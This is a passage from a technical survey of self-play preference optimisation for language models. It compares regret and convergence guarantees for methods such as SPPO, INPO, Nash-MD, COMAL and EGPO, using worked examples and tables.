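With 10 candidate responses, $\log|Y|$ is 2.30. The bound then requires about 460 rounds at $\eta = 5$ to guarantee that no opponent beats the average policy more than 55% of the time, an excess of 0.05 over 1/2. Halving the excess to 0.025 takes four times as many rounds. After 3 rounds, even with the best $\eta$, the bound on the excess is 0.62, which is uninformative because a win rate cannot exceed 1/2 by more than 0.5.

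These counts depend on the constants in the proof. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) first proves a simpler bound with $T/(2\eta)$ instead of $T/(8\eta)$. Under that bound, the same guarantee would require 1,842 rounds.

If $\eta$ stays fixed, the term $1/(8\eta)$ does not shrink with more training, so $\eta$ must grow with the planned number of rounds, $T$. Developers who do not know $T$ in advance can raise $\eta$ as they go. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) describes a schedule that amounts to $\eta_t = \tfrac12\sqrt{t/\log|Y|}$ and has a regret of at most $\sqrt{T\log|Y|}$ for every $T$. This schedule needs twice as many rounds to reach the same guarantee as a fixed $\eta$ chosen for a known $T$.

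These are worst-case figures, and the excess in a particular game can be much smaller. In the worked example, the bound for 41 rounds at $\eta = 0.5$ allows an excess of 0.26, but the actual excess is 0.012. One reason is that the rewards in any round of this game differ by at most 0.5, which alone cuts the drift term to a quarter.

### Long responses

For long texts, $\log|Y|$ is very large. It is 1,151 for the $10^{500}$ responses of 100 tokens counted earlier, so the guarantee of 55% would take about 230,000 rounds. The proof used $\log|Y|$ only as an upper limit on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_1)$, though. Keeping the divergence itself gives a bound for each opponent:

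$$P(\pi'\succ\bar\pi_T) \le \frac12 + \frac{\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_1)}{T} + \frac{1}{8\eta}$$

An opponent that resembles the starting model is then much easier to guard against. Suppose $\pi'$ answers as $\pi_1$ would, but only with responses from a set to which $\pi_1$ assigns a total probability of 1%. The divergence of $\pi'$ from $\pi_1$ is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ for any such set, even one made up of the responses that the judge likes best.

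| Opponent | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_1)$ | Rounds to hold it to 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Any of 10 responses, uniform start | 2.3 | 460 |
| Restricted to 1% of the starting model's output | 4.6 | 920 |
| One 100-token response, each token with probability 1/2 under $\pi_1$ | 69 | 14,000 |
| Any 100-token response, uniform start | 1,151 | 230,000 |

*A parameter-free hedging algorithm* (2009) describes a similar result for general decision problems, where regret to the best fraction $\epsilon$ of the options grows as $\sqrt{T\log(1/\epsilon)}$, but notes that the step size must be chosen for that $\epsilon$. The figures in the table all use $\eta = 5$ because they have the same target excess, but the number of rounds still matters. After 920 rounds at this setting, the bound allows the single 100-token response in the third row to win 90% of the time.

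Starting from a fine-tuned model therefore limits the guarantee to opponents whose responses are distributed roughly like that model's. It does not improve the bound on the duality gap, which has to cover every opponent. Some response always has a probability of at most $1/|Y|$ under $\pi_1$, so the largest possible divergence is at least $\log|Y|$, and it is far larger if the model gives most strings of tokens a probability far below $1/|Y|$.

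### What SPO, SPPO and DNO prove

SPO has the most general theorem. Swamy and colleagues prove that if a single learner uses any no-regret rule against its own policies, the duality gap of its average policy is at most twice its average regret. They assume that the policy class is convex, meaning that any mixture of its policies is also in the class. The main theorem also assumes that the learner receives the exact expected preference, but an extension covers learners that receive only the preference between sampled responses.

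When responses are built one action at a time, the convergence bound grows in proportion to their length. With $H$ actions and $|A|$ choices for each, the bound after $T$ rounds is $8H\sqrt{\log|A|/T}$ on a scale from −1 to 1. If the actions are 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, guaranteeing that no opponent wins more than 55% of the time would take about 184 million rounds, compared with 230,000 for an update on whole responses.

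Swamy and colleagues also prove a faster rate for the easy case where one policy beats all the others by more than a margin $\Delta$ and no two of the others differ by more than $\Delta$. The gap of the average then falls roughly as $|\Pi|/(\Delta T)$. The equation for the summed gains suggests that this happens because the policy's steps shrink once it settles on the winner, and the drift terms stop accumulating. But the bound grows with the number of policies instead of its logarithm, so it is useful only when there are few candidates.

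In SPPO's Theorem 4.1, Wu, Sun and colleagues apply the argument to language models and show that the duality gap of the average policy falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ if $\eta$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. The theorem assumes that every round reaches its update target exactly, and it uses the true value of $\log Z_t$ rather than the constant that replaces it in practice. The factor multiplying $1/\sqrt{T}$, which Wu and colleagues describe as a large constant, depends on the smallest probability that the starting model gives to any response.

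The training runs use $\eta = 0.001$, which makes the term $1/(8\eta)$ equal to 125, so the bound is vacuous for any number of rounds. The theorem justifies the form of the update, but it doesn't explain why three rounds at that setting should produce a good model.

The theoretical version of DNO returns the same mixture of the policies from all rounds. Rosset and colleagues use the SPO proof to show that it converges, which again requires exact updates. They expect the update error from learning each policy on limited data to add to the gap, but they do not include that error in the proof.

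### Predicting the next reward

*On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* points out that no algorithm can improve on regret of order $\sqrt{T\log|Y|}$ when the rewards are arbitrary. But in self-play the rewards depend on the opponent, which is the learner's own policy, and that policy changes only a little in each round. The last reward is therefore a good prediction of the next one.

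An *optimistic* update uses this prediction. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, build a method called ONPO on it. ONPO keeps an auxiliary policy that follows the ordinary update with the rewards observed so far. The policy that generates the next responses goes one step further, as if the latest rewards were about to occur again. With exact updates, the two steps combine into one formula:

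$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{2r_t(y) - r_{t-1}(y)}{\eta}\right)$$

The exponent equals $r_t + (r_t - r_{t-1})$, so the update depends on both the current reward and how it is changing. In the worked example, an optimistic update starts to favour C sooner once A becomes common, which dampens the cycle.

The proof replaces the drift term with a charge for wrong predictions. Let $\delta_t$ be the total variation distance between $\pi_t$ and $\pi_{t-1}$, and let $D$ be the largest possible value of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_1)$. In the convention used here, the regret is at most

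$$\eta D + \frac1\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_y\big(r_t(y)-r_{t-1}(y)\big)^2 - \eta\sum_{t=2}^{T}\delta_t^2$$

The middle sum is the charge for wrong predictions, and the last sum is a credit for movement. Since the rewards change only when the policy does, no reward changes by more than $2\delta_t$, and each charge after the first round is at most $4\delta_t^2/\eta$. When $\eta$ is 2 or more, the credit covers it. Only the first round remains, where there is no earlier reward to predict from, and it costs at most $1/\eta$. At $\eta = 2$ the total regret is thus at most $2D + \tfrac12$, however many rounds follow, and the excess over 1/2 is at most

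$$\frac{2D + \frac12}{T}$$

The paper's theorem gives a smaller bound on the duality gap, $4\sqrt{D}/T$, but its proof supports that bound only when $D$ is at most 1/4. A uniform start over two responses exceeds this limit, with $D = \log 2 \approx 0.69$. The correction changes the constant but not the $1/T$ rate.

With 10 candidates, the optimistic bound guarantees that every opponent is held to 55% after about 100 rounds instead of 460. The advantage grows with precision, and a guarantee of 50.5% takes about 1,000 rounds instead of 46,000. For a uniform start over 100-token texts, holding every opponent to 55% still takes about 46,000 rounds. The optimistic bound is weaker in very short runs, and with 10 candidates it is larger than the ordinary bound until about round 23.

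ONPO trains both policies on the same batch, so it needs no extra comparisons, but it has to train twice on each batch. Its published runs lasted three or five rounds and used the equivalent of $\eta = 0.01$, whereas the proof requires $\eta$ to be at least 2. Their benchmark gains therefore cannot confirm the $1/T$ rate.

The cancellation requires both players to use the same policy and have opposite interests. If each player has its own judge, as in one variant of MNPO, controlling each player's regret is harder. Ha (2026), in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, proves that the one-line optimistic update still keeps every player's regret below a constant if the steps are small enough. The average play then approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed move. This is weaker than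 a Nash equilibrium. The proof gives no explicit value for the constant, so it can't be used to calculate how many rounds are needed.

### Can developers use the average policy?

Running the average policy means keeping every checkpoint, the saved copy of the model from each round. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, call this prohibitive in storage and computation, and Rosset and colleagues consider a mixture of checkpoints unrealistic to deploy. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, so 460 checkpoints would take up 6.4 terabytes. Each answer needs only one checkpoint, but a server would have to keep them all ready or load one for each request. Three checkpoints would be easy to keep, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for the average after only three rounds.

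Averaging the networks' parameters would give a single model, but its policy would differ from the mixture because a network's output probabilities are not a linear function of its parameters. Munos and colleagues propose a method of this kind, Nash-EMA, in which the opponent is a running average of past parameters that gives more weight to recent ones. The regret argument does not apply to this method. Another option is to train one model to imitate responses sampled from the mixture. If the model came within a total variation distance of 0.02 of the mixture, no opponent's win rate against it would be more than 0.02 higher than against the mixture. That would restore most of the guarantee, though the training would introduce its own error.

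In practice, developers deploy one checkpoint rather than the average. The practical versions of SPO and DNO choose it by validation, and ONPO returns the last one. A good average doesn't imply that any of its members is good. If a player cycles through rock, paper and scissors, the average is the equilibrium strategy, but each of the three policies loses every game to the move that beats it.

An experiment by Swamy and colleagues with a simulated four-legged robot shows how the average policy can differ from a single checkpoint. The judge compares where two runs end on a plane. A run loses to any run that ends in the 45-degree slice just ahead of it, and within a slice the judge prefers the run that ends further from the centre. No direction is best, so the equilibrium spreads its end points evenly around the centre. During training, the robot's end point kept sweeping round in full circles.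 The even spread appeared across training as a whole, so a single checkpoint would not necessarily have it.

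## What makes the latest policy itself converge?

Developers usually deploy a single checkpoint, but exact self-play updates guarantee convergence only for the average policy. Several changes to the update make the latest policy spiral in toward the equilibrium instead of away from it. The explanation below assumes that every round reaches its update target exactly and that the preference function is known.

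### A game with a penalty for leaving the reference

Munos and colleagues charge each player for moving away from the reference policy. If the players choose $\pi$ and $\pi'$, the first player's payoff becomes

$$P_\tau(\pi\succ\pi') = P(\pi\succ\pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The last term adds the opponent's penalty to the first player's payoff, so the two payoffs still sum to 1. As in RLHF, the penalty keeps the policy near responses that the learned judge can assess accurately. Munos and colleagues add that developers may want to keep the policy near a model they know to be safe.

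Against a fixed opponent, the best reply multiplies each reference probability by an exponential function of the win rate, by the same calculation that gave the update target. At equilibrium a policy is the best reply to itself, so

$$\pi^*_\tau(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(P(y\succ\pi^*_\tau)/\tau\big)$$

Only one policy satisfies this equation. Suppose that $\pi$ and $\pi'$ both do. Take logarithms of the two equations, subtract one from the other, and compare the average of the difference under $\pi$ with its average under $\pi'$. The reference policy and the normalising constants cancel, leaving

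$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi') + \mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi) = \frac1\tau\big[P(\pi\succ\pi) - P(\pi\succ\pi') - P(\pi'\succ\pi) + P(\pi'\succ\pi')\big]$$

The first and last win rates are each 1/2, and the middle two sum to 1, so the right-hand side is zero. Both divergences must then be zero, so $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the same policy, whereas the original game may have more than one equilibrium.

### Why the latest policy settles

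INPO aims for this equilibrium. Its update target, as before, is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\tau/\eta}\;\pi_t(y)^{1-\tau/\eta}\;\exp\!\big(r_t(y)/\eta\big)$$

The pull towards the reference makes early advantages fade instead of accumulating forever.

To measure the effect, write the equilibrium equation in the same form, subtract the update from it, and compare averages under $\pi^*_\tau$ and $\pi_{t+1}$ as before. The result is

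$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_{t+1}) + \frac\tau\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\|\pi^*_\tau) = \Big(1-\frac\tau\eta\Big)\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_t) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\|\pi_t)\Big] + \frac{E_t}{\eta}$$

$$E_t = \sum_y\big(\pi^*_\tau(y)-\pi_{t+1}(y)\big)\big(r_{t+1}(y)-r_t(y)\big)$$

The error $E_t$ appears because the update uses rewards measured against the old policy, which are one round out of date. It is the source of the outward drift. If the step is $\delta$ and the new policy is a total variation distance $d$ from the equilibrium, $E_t$ is at most $2d\delta$. By Pinsker's inequality, the two divergences that involve only $\pi_{t+1}$ and its neighbours are at least $2d^2$ and $2\delta^2$. Together they outweigh the error whenever

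$$\eta \ge \tau + \frac{1}{4\tau}$$

and then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\,\|\,\pi_{t+1}) \le \Big(1-\frac\tau\eta\Big)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

Every round removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining divergence. Papers call this *linear* convergence, although the divergence falls exponentially. In COMAL, Liu and colleagues prove a version with the factor $1-\tau/(2\eta)$ and the stricter limit $\eta\ge\tau+1/(2\tau)$, because their proof discards the second term on the left.

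A weaker penalty slows convergence sharply. With $\tau = 0.1$, the smallest $\eta$ that the proof allows is 2.6, and the divergence at least halves every 18 rounds. With $\tau = 0.01$, $\eta$ must be at least 25, and halving can take about 1,700 rounds.

The proof's condition is stricter than necessary. In the worked example with a uniform reference, a linear approximation near the equilibrium shows that the policy converges when $\eta$ exceeds about 0.11 at $\tau = 0.1$, or about 0.50 at $\tau = 0.01$. At $\tau = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 17% a round, whereas the same $\eta$ without a penalty produced the outward spiral. Liu and colleagues report that published INPO runs set $\tau/\eta$ to one third. That ratio satisfies the proof's condition only if $\tau$ is at least 0.35.

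### Nash-MD plays against a blend

Munos and colleagues proposed an earlier method, Nash-MD, that changes the opponent as well. It first forms a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies:

$$\pi^{\mathrm{mix}}_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\tau/\eta}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\tau/\eta}$$

The policy then updates from this mixture, using win rates against it:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi^{\mathrm{mix}}_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(P(y\succ\pi^{\mathrm{mix}}_t)/\eta\big)$$

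INPO's update has the same first factor but computes win rates against $\pi_t$. In Nash-MD, the opponent is always partly the reference policy, so it changes less from round to round.

Munos and colleagues prove that one round gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\,\|\,\pi_{t+1}) \le \Big(1-\frac{\tau}{\eta_t}\Big)\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\,\|\,\pi_t) + \frac{2}{\eta_t^2}$$

With a fixed $\eta$, this bound stops improving at about $2/(\tau\eta)$. The reason is that a policy which no longer changes is then a best reply to the mixture, and so is generally a little off the equilibrium. The penalty on movement must therefore grow. With $\eta_t = \tau(t+2)/2$, the latest policy satisfies

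$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\,\|\,\pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}$$

This is much slower than linear convergence. Suppose there are three answers, the reference is uniform and $\tau = 0.1$, and we want a divergence of at most 0.005, which keeps the total variation distance within 0.05. The bound for Nash-MD guarantees this after 160,000 rounds, while the contraction for INPO's update guarantees it within 138.

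Nash-MD's bound doesn't depend on the number of possible responses or the smallest reference probability. Munos and colleagues present this as an advantage over an earlier theorem for the update that INPO uses, in which the convergence speed depended on that probability. The newer contraction has a rate that doesn't depend on either quantity, so Nash-MD no longer has this advantage.

Sampling from the mixture is also difficult. A language model generates one token at a time, and mixing the two models' next-token probabilities doesn't give the geometric mixture of their probabilities for whole responses. Practical versions of Nash-MD therefore use an approximation.

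### How far the penalty moves the equilibrium

In the worked example with a uniform reference, the equilibrium equation of the penalised game reduces to

$$\pi(A) = \frac13 + \frac{\tau}{0.6}\log\frac{\pi(C)}{\pi(B)}, \quad \pi(B) = \frac16 + \frac{\tau}{0.6}\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(C)}, \quad \pi(C) = \frac12 + \frac{\tau}{0.6}\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)}$$

The second term in each equation is the bias that the penalty introduces. For small $\tau$ it is about $1.83\tau$ for A, $-0.68\tau$ for B and $-1.16\tau$ for C. Solving the equations numerically gives the following policies.

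| $\tau$ | A | B | C | Win rate of the best opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.356 | 0.320 | 0.324 | 0.564 |
| 0.1 | 0.437 | 0.196 | 0.366 | 0.522 |
| 0.01 | 0.352 | 0.161 | 0.487 | 0.503 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

At $\tau = 1$ the policy barely differs from the reference. At $\tau = 0.1$ it answers A more often than C, the opposite of the Nash policy's order, but no opponent beats it more than 52.2% of the time.

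For any preferences, the definition of equilibrium gives a simple bound on the cost of the penalty. No opponent can gain by replacing $\pi^*_\tau$ in the penalised game, so

$$P(\pi'\succ\pi^*_\tau) \le \frac12 + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The penalised equilibrium is therefore hard to beat with answers that the reference model would plausibly write. At $\tau = 0.01$, an opponent restricted to the best 1% of the reference model's responses wins at most 54.6% of comparisons. The bound is uninformative against the single 100-token response considered earlier, whose divergence is 69. Liu and colleagues correctly object that a penalised equilibrium no longer guarantees a 50% win rate against every policy, but the loss may be small against opponents close to the reference.

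The penalty can also change a policy's answers greatly with little effect on its win rate. If the judge prefers one of two answers with probability 0.51, the Nash policy always gives that answer. If the reference policy gives each answer half the time and $\tau = 0.1$, the penalised policy gives the preferred answer only 52.5% of the time, but the best opponent wins only 50.5% of comparisons against it. The difference matters more if the aim is to choose the majority's answer than if the aim is to win comparisons.

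Other penalties lead to different equilibria. Regularised self-play policy optimisation (RSPO), a 2025 framework, lets developers choose which divergence to use as the penalty. The choice matters most for weak responses. Under the usual penalty with $\tau = 0.01$, if a response's win rate is 0.3 below the best, its odds against the best response fall by a factor of $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion. Reversing the penalty to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ makes the best reply proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/(c-r(y))$, where $c$ is a constant above the highest reward. The same response could then keep up to about 3% of its reference probability. The reversed penalty therefore preserves more of the reference model's variety, including its bad answers.

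A developer can approach the original equilibrium by choosing a small $\tau$. Halving $\tau$ halves the bound on the bias but roughly quadruples the number of rounds the contraction takes. In the newer version of their paper, Liu and colleagues conclude that reaching a duality gap of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The average policy of ordinary self-play converges at a similar rate, but this method produces a single policy.

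This guarantee applies only to a final round chosen in advance. In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) ask for a guarantee that holds after every round, without setting the penalty for a particular number of rounds. They point out that otherwise one could run any no-regret method for $T-1$ rounds and return its average in round $T$. The objection is convincing for small games, but for language models a single trained policy is still easier to deploy than an average of policies.

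### Moving the reference

A fixed reference leaves a permanent bias, so Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) update the reference in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO). They solve one penalised game, use its equilibrium as the reference for the next, and repeat. They call the reference a magnet because it attracts the policy. Liu and colleagues independently proposed the same scheme in COMAL, using INPO to solve each game.

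Let $\pi^{(n)}$ be the reference in one game and $\pi^{(n+1)}$ the equilibrium of that game. Then

$$\pi^{(n+1)}(y) \propto \pi^{(n)}(y)\,\exp\!\big(P(y\succ\pi^{(n+1)})/\tau\big)$$

This looks like the ordinary self-play update, except that the win rate is measured against the new policy instead of the old one. Solving the game is a way to find a policy that appears on both sides of its own update. Averaging the logarithm of the formula, first under a Nash policy $\pi^*$ and then under $\pi^{(n+1)}$, gives

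$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi^{(n+1)}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi^{(n)}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(n+1)}\|\pi^{(n)}) - \frac{P(\pi^*\succ\pi^{(n+1)})-\frac12}{\tau}$$

The divergence between successive policies, which moved ordinary self-play away from the Nash policy, now has a minus sign, so it reduces the distance. The last term can't increase the distance, since no policy beats $\pi^*$ on average. Each solved game therefore brings the policy closer to the Nash policy for any $\tau$, so the penalty doesn't need to shrink.

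In the worked example with $\tau = 0.1$ and a uniform start, the equilibrium of the first game is (0.437, 0.196, 0.366). Using it as the reference for the second game gives (0.428, 0.133, 0.439). The divergence of the Nash policy from the uniform start is 0.087, and it falls to 0.038 after the first game and 0.019 after the second. Under a linear approximation, it should keep roughly halving with each game. With a smaller $\tau$, each game would make more progress but take longer to solve.

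To prove that the series reaches a Nash policy, Liu and colleagues sum the equation over all games. The starting divergence from $\pi^*$ is finite, so the divergences between successive policies have a finite sum and shrink to zero. Shrinking steps alone don't prove convergence, but the divergence from $\pi^*$ also never grows. If $\pi^*$ gives every response a positive probability, this keeps every probability above a fixed floor. The limit is then a policy that the update leaves unchanged and that gives every response a positive probability, so it is a Nash policy.

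This argument assumes that some Nash policy gives positive probability to exactly the responses that the initial model can produce. The assumption fails when a prompt has a Condorcet winner or when the language model can write nonsense, though Liu and colleagues call it mild. When there is a Condorcet winner, the same equation shows convergence without the assumption. The sum of the last terms is also finite, so the winner's advantage over the latest policy shrinks to zero, and only a policy that always gives the winning answer removes that advantage. Wang and colleagues state convergence for any starting reference policy that gives every response positive probability, without requiring the Nash policy to do the same.

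Solving each game exactly would take infinitely many updates. Liu and colleagues prove that the series still converges if the error in game $t$ falls at least as fast as $1/t^4$, with a sufficiently small constant. Since the solver converges linearly, the number of updates per game grows only with the logarithm of $t$. Wang and colleagues also extend their theorem to approximate solutions. Neither argument gives a convergence rate for the series as a whole.

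Liu and colleagues also ran INPO and COMAL on the three-answer cycle in which SPPO and repeated DPO failed to settle. The cycle's Nash policy is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11), and every method started at (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). INPO settled at a different policy. Solving the equilibrium equation with their $\tau$ of 0.1 and the starting policy as the reference gives about (0.27, 0.28, 0.45) for that policy, against which the best opponent wins 52.9% of the time. COMAL, run for 200 games of 25 updates each, was the only method that reached the Nash policy, and its gap fell below $10^{-9}$.

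The experiment confirms the mechanism in a game where the support assumption holds and the updates are almost exact. It took 5,000 updates, far more than developers make when each one requires new responses, new judgements and another training run.

### Looking ahead

Solving a whole game finds a policy that does well against its own next version. A cheaper approach is to guess what that next version will be. The *extragradient* method makes a trial update first:

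$$\pi_{t+1/2}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\exp\!\big(P(y\succ\pi_t)/\eta\big), \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\exp\!\big(P(y\succ\pi_{t+1/2})/\eta\big)$$

The second update starts again from $\pi_t$ but uses win rates against the trial policy. This version is called Mirror Prox in optimisation theory, and it needs two batches of responses and two training runs per round. Optimistic multiplicative weights, the rule behind ONPO, avoids the second batch by extrapolating from the last two sets of rewards.

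A linear approximation near the equilibrium of the worked example illustrates the effect. With $\eta = 0.5$, it gives these average changes in the divergence from the Nash policy.

| Update | Change in divergence per round |
|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | +4.0% |
| Extragradient | −3.8% |
| Optimistic | −4.2% |
| Penalised game with moving reference, solved exactly ($\tau = 0.5$) | −3.8% |

The trial update gives nearly the same benefit as solving a whole penalised game, at the cost of one extra update.

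Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that the latest policy under optimistic multiplicative weights converges to a Nash policy of the original game, without any penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Their theorem has two main conditions. First, at least one Nash policy must give every response a positive probability, though it need not be the only Nash policy. Second, $\eta$ must be greater than $2L$, where $L$ is the largest amount by which any win probability exceeds one half. In the worked example $L$ is 0.3, so $\eta$ must exceed 0.6. Any $\eta$ above 1 always meets the second condition.

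Convergence then has two phases. During the first, the burn-in, the policy may oscillate or appear to have settled on a few responses while the probability of a rare response that beats them slowly grows. The proof tracks this growth with a second measure of progress, because the distance to the Nash policy may hardly change. The second phase begins once that distance is small compared with the smallest probability in the Nash policy. From then on, a bound on the divergence shrinks by at least a fixed fraction every round.

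Both phases depend on $\varepsilon$, the smallest probability in the limiting Nash policy, and on a constant $C$ that measures how strongly the rewards signal a departure from equilibrium. The exponential rate in the second phase is of order $\varepsilon^3C^2/\eta^2$ when $\eta$ is well above its limit. The bound on the burn-in contains the factor

$$\frac{|Y|^2}{C^4\varepsilon^6}$$

For the worked example, $1/\varepsilon^6$ is about 47,000, a large improvement on the factor of $3^{24}$, or about 280 billion, in an earlier theorem by other researchers. The new result is still useless for language models, because with only ten responses, $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.1 and $|Y|^2/\varepsilon^6$ is at least 100 million. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that neither phase of their analysis is tight, and the approximation above shows much faster progress near equilibrium.

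The condition on the Nash policy is also strict. Every response must win exactly half its comparisons against a policy that meets the condition, and typical preferences don't allow this when the number of responses is even. A Condorcet winner also rules out such a policy, but the earlier theorem covers that case because it requires a unique equilibrium and allows some responses to have zero probability.

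No version of optimistic multiplicative weights gives the latest policy a useful convergence rate in all games. Cai and colleagues cite a proof that the latest policy can take arbitrarily long to approach equilibrium, even in games where each player has two moves. They fix this by setting the policy in every round to the running average of another optimistic sequence. The duality gap then falls in proportion to $\log|Y|/T$ after every round, with no assumption about which responses the Nash policy includes. However, a language model would have to be trained to imitate each new average.

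Chen and colleagues tested their method on randomly generated games, most of them built to satisfy the condition on the Nash policy. With 10 responses and a separate parameter for each, the optimistic update converged linearly in every game, while methods with a reference penalty of 0.001 levelled off at a gap that depended on the penalty. With 100 responses and a neural network, the optimistic update still did best. SPPO, MPO and ONPO failed to converge, possibly because they had only 10 gradient steps to solve each round's training problem. The experiments did not include a language model, and the training loss drew pairs uniformly from all possible responses, which is impossible with text.

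Zhou, Fazel and Du's extragradient preference optimisation (EGPO) combines a trial update with a reference penalty. Chen and colleagues list it as needing roughly $1/\epsilon$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, to reach a duality gap of $\epsilon$ in the original game. The trial update allows larger steps at a given penalty strength $\tau$, so a small $\tau$ slows convergence less than it does in INPO. Each half of an EGPO round needs only one gradient step, whereas INPO solves a training problem in every round.

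### When preferences are close to a set of scores

The bounds so far treat every preference function as if it could be strongly cyclic. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, prove a rate that improves as preferences become easier to describe with scores. Let $s$ be the smallest number for which some scores $f$ satisfy

$$\big|\,P(y\succ y') - \tfrac12 - \big(f(y)-f(y')\big)\,\big| \le s$$

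for every pair of responses. In the worked example, the best choice gives A a score of 0.1 and the other two zero. This predicts probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 for the three preferences in the cycle, instead of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so $s$ is 0.2.

Their algorithm works on the penalised game and trains two policies in each round. It first finds the opponent's best penalised reply to the current policy, then updates the current policy against that reply. If the previous-policy penalty is $s^2/\tau$, the divergence from equilibrium shrinks each round by at least the factor

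$$\frac{1}{1+\tau^2/s^2}$$

At $\tau = 0.1$, this removes at least 20% each round in the worked example. The latest policy of Nash Mirror Prox, a 2025 method by Tiapkin and colleagues, also converges linearly to the penalised equilibrium. Koriyama and Liang say that its rate, like other earlier ones, depends on the largest preference instead of $s$. Replacing $s$ in the formula with the largest margin, 0.3, would reduce the guaranteed progress to 10% each round.

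The difference is much larger when the judge follows a Bradley–Terry model and the rewards are close together, because the logistic curve is almost straight over that range. With rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, the largest margin is 0.23 but $s$ is only 0.005. At $\tau = 0.1$, a single round would remove more than 99% of the divergence.

If $s$ is smaller than $\tau$, the algorithm can even drop the penalty for leaving the previous policy. Koriyama and Liang also study a simpler version of this case, in which each new policy is the best penalised reply to the previous one, starting from the reference policy. The first round approximately gives the RLHF solution with average win rates as rewards. The second adds the main correction for preferences that scores cannot represent, and later rounds make smaller changes.

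This may explain why two or three rounds of self-play might be enough, but only when $s/\tau$ is small. In the worked example, the ratio is 20 at $\tau = 0.01$. Developers must also know $s$ to choose the right penalty. They can estimate $s$ by adding up the three margins around each triple of responses and taking the largest absolute total, which lies between $s$ and $3s$, but searching every triple of possible texts is infeasible.

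The table compares the guarantees under exact updates. Extra cost is relative to one round of ordinary self-play.

| Method | Game solved | Rate for the latest policy | Main conditions | Extra cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Penalised | Divergence at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$ | $\eta$ grows each round | Sampling from a geometric mixture |
| INPO | Penalised | Divergence shrinks by factor $1-\tau/\eta$ | $\eta\ge\tau+1/(4\tau)$ | Reference probabilities of the sampled responses |
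| MPO | Original | Converges, with linear convergence inside each game | Starting policy includes every response | Little per update, but many updates per game |
| COMAL | Original | Converges, with linear convergence inside each game | A Nash policy includes every response of the initial model | A few per cent per update, but many updates per game |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Original | Linear after a burn-in | A Nash policy includes every response; $\eta>2L$ | Storage of the previous rewards or policy |
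| EGPO | Penalised, with small $\tau$ to approximate the original | About $1/\epsilon$ rounds for gap $\epsilon$ | $\tau$ chosen for the target gap | A second batch of comparisons and a second update |
| Nash Mirror Prox | Penalised | Linear, slower when the largest preference is strong relative to $\tau$ | Step size small enough | A second update |
| Mirror descent of Koriyama and Liang | Penalised | Divergence shrinks by factor $1/(1+\tau^2/s^2)$ | Penalty set using $s$ | A second policy trained as the opponent |

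## How close does a policy learned from finite data come to the intended update?

The guarantees so far assume that every round reaches its update target exactly. In practice, each round trains on a limited sample of responses, so its policy $\pi_{t+1}$ differs from the target $\tilde\pi_{t+1}$. The update error is the total variation distance between the two. Rosset and colleagues prove a bound on this error for a single round of DNO.

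### What the theorem states

In the theoretical version of DNO, each round draws $N$ prompts and samples a pair of responses to each. It then picks the policy in the class $\Pi$ with the lowest cross-entropy loss on those pairs. Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi_{t+1}(\cdot\mid x),\,\tilde\pi_{t+1}(\cdot\mid x)\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; c\,\frac{C_t\,R^2\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

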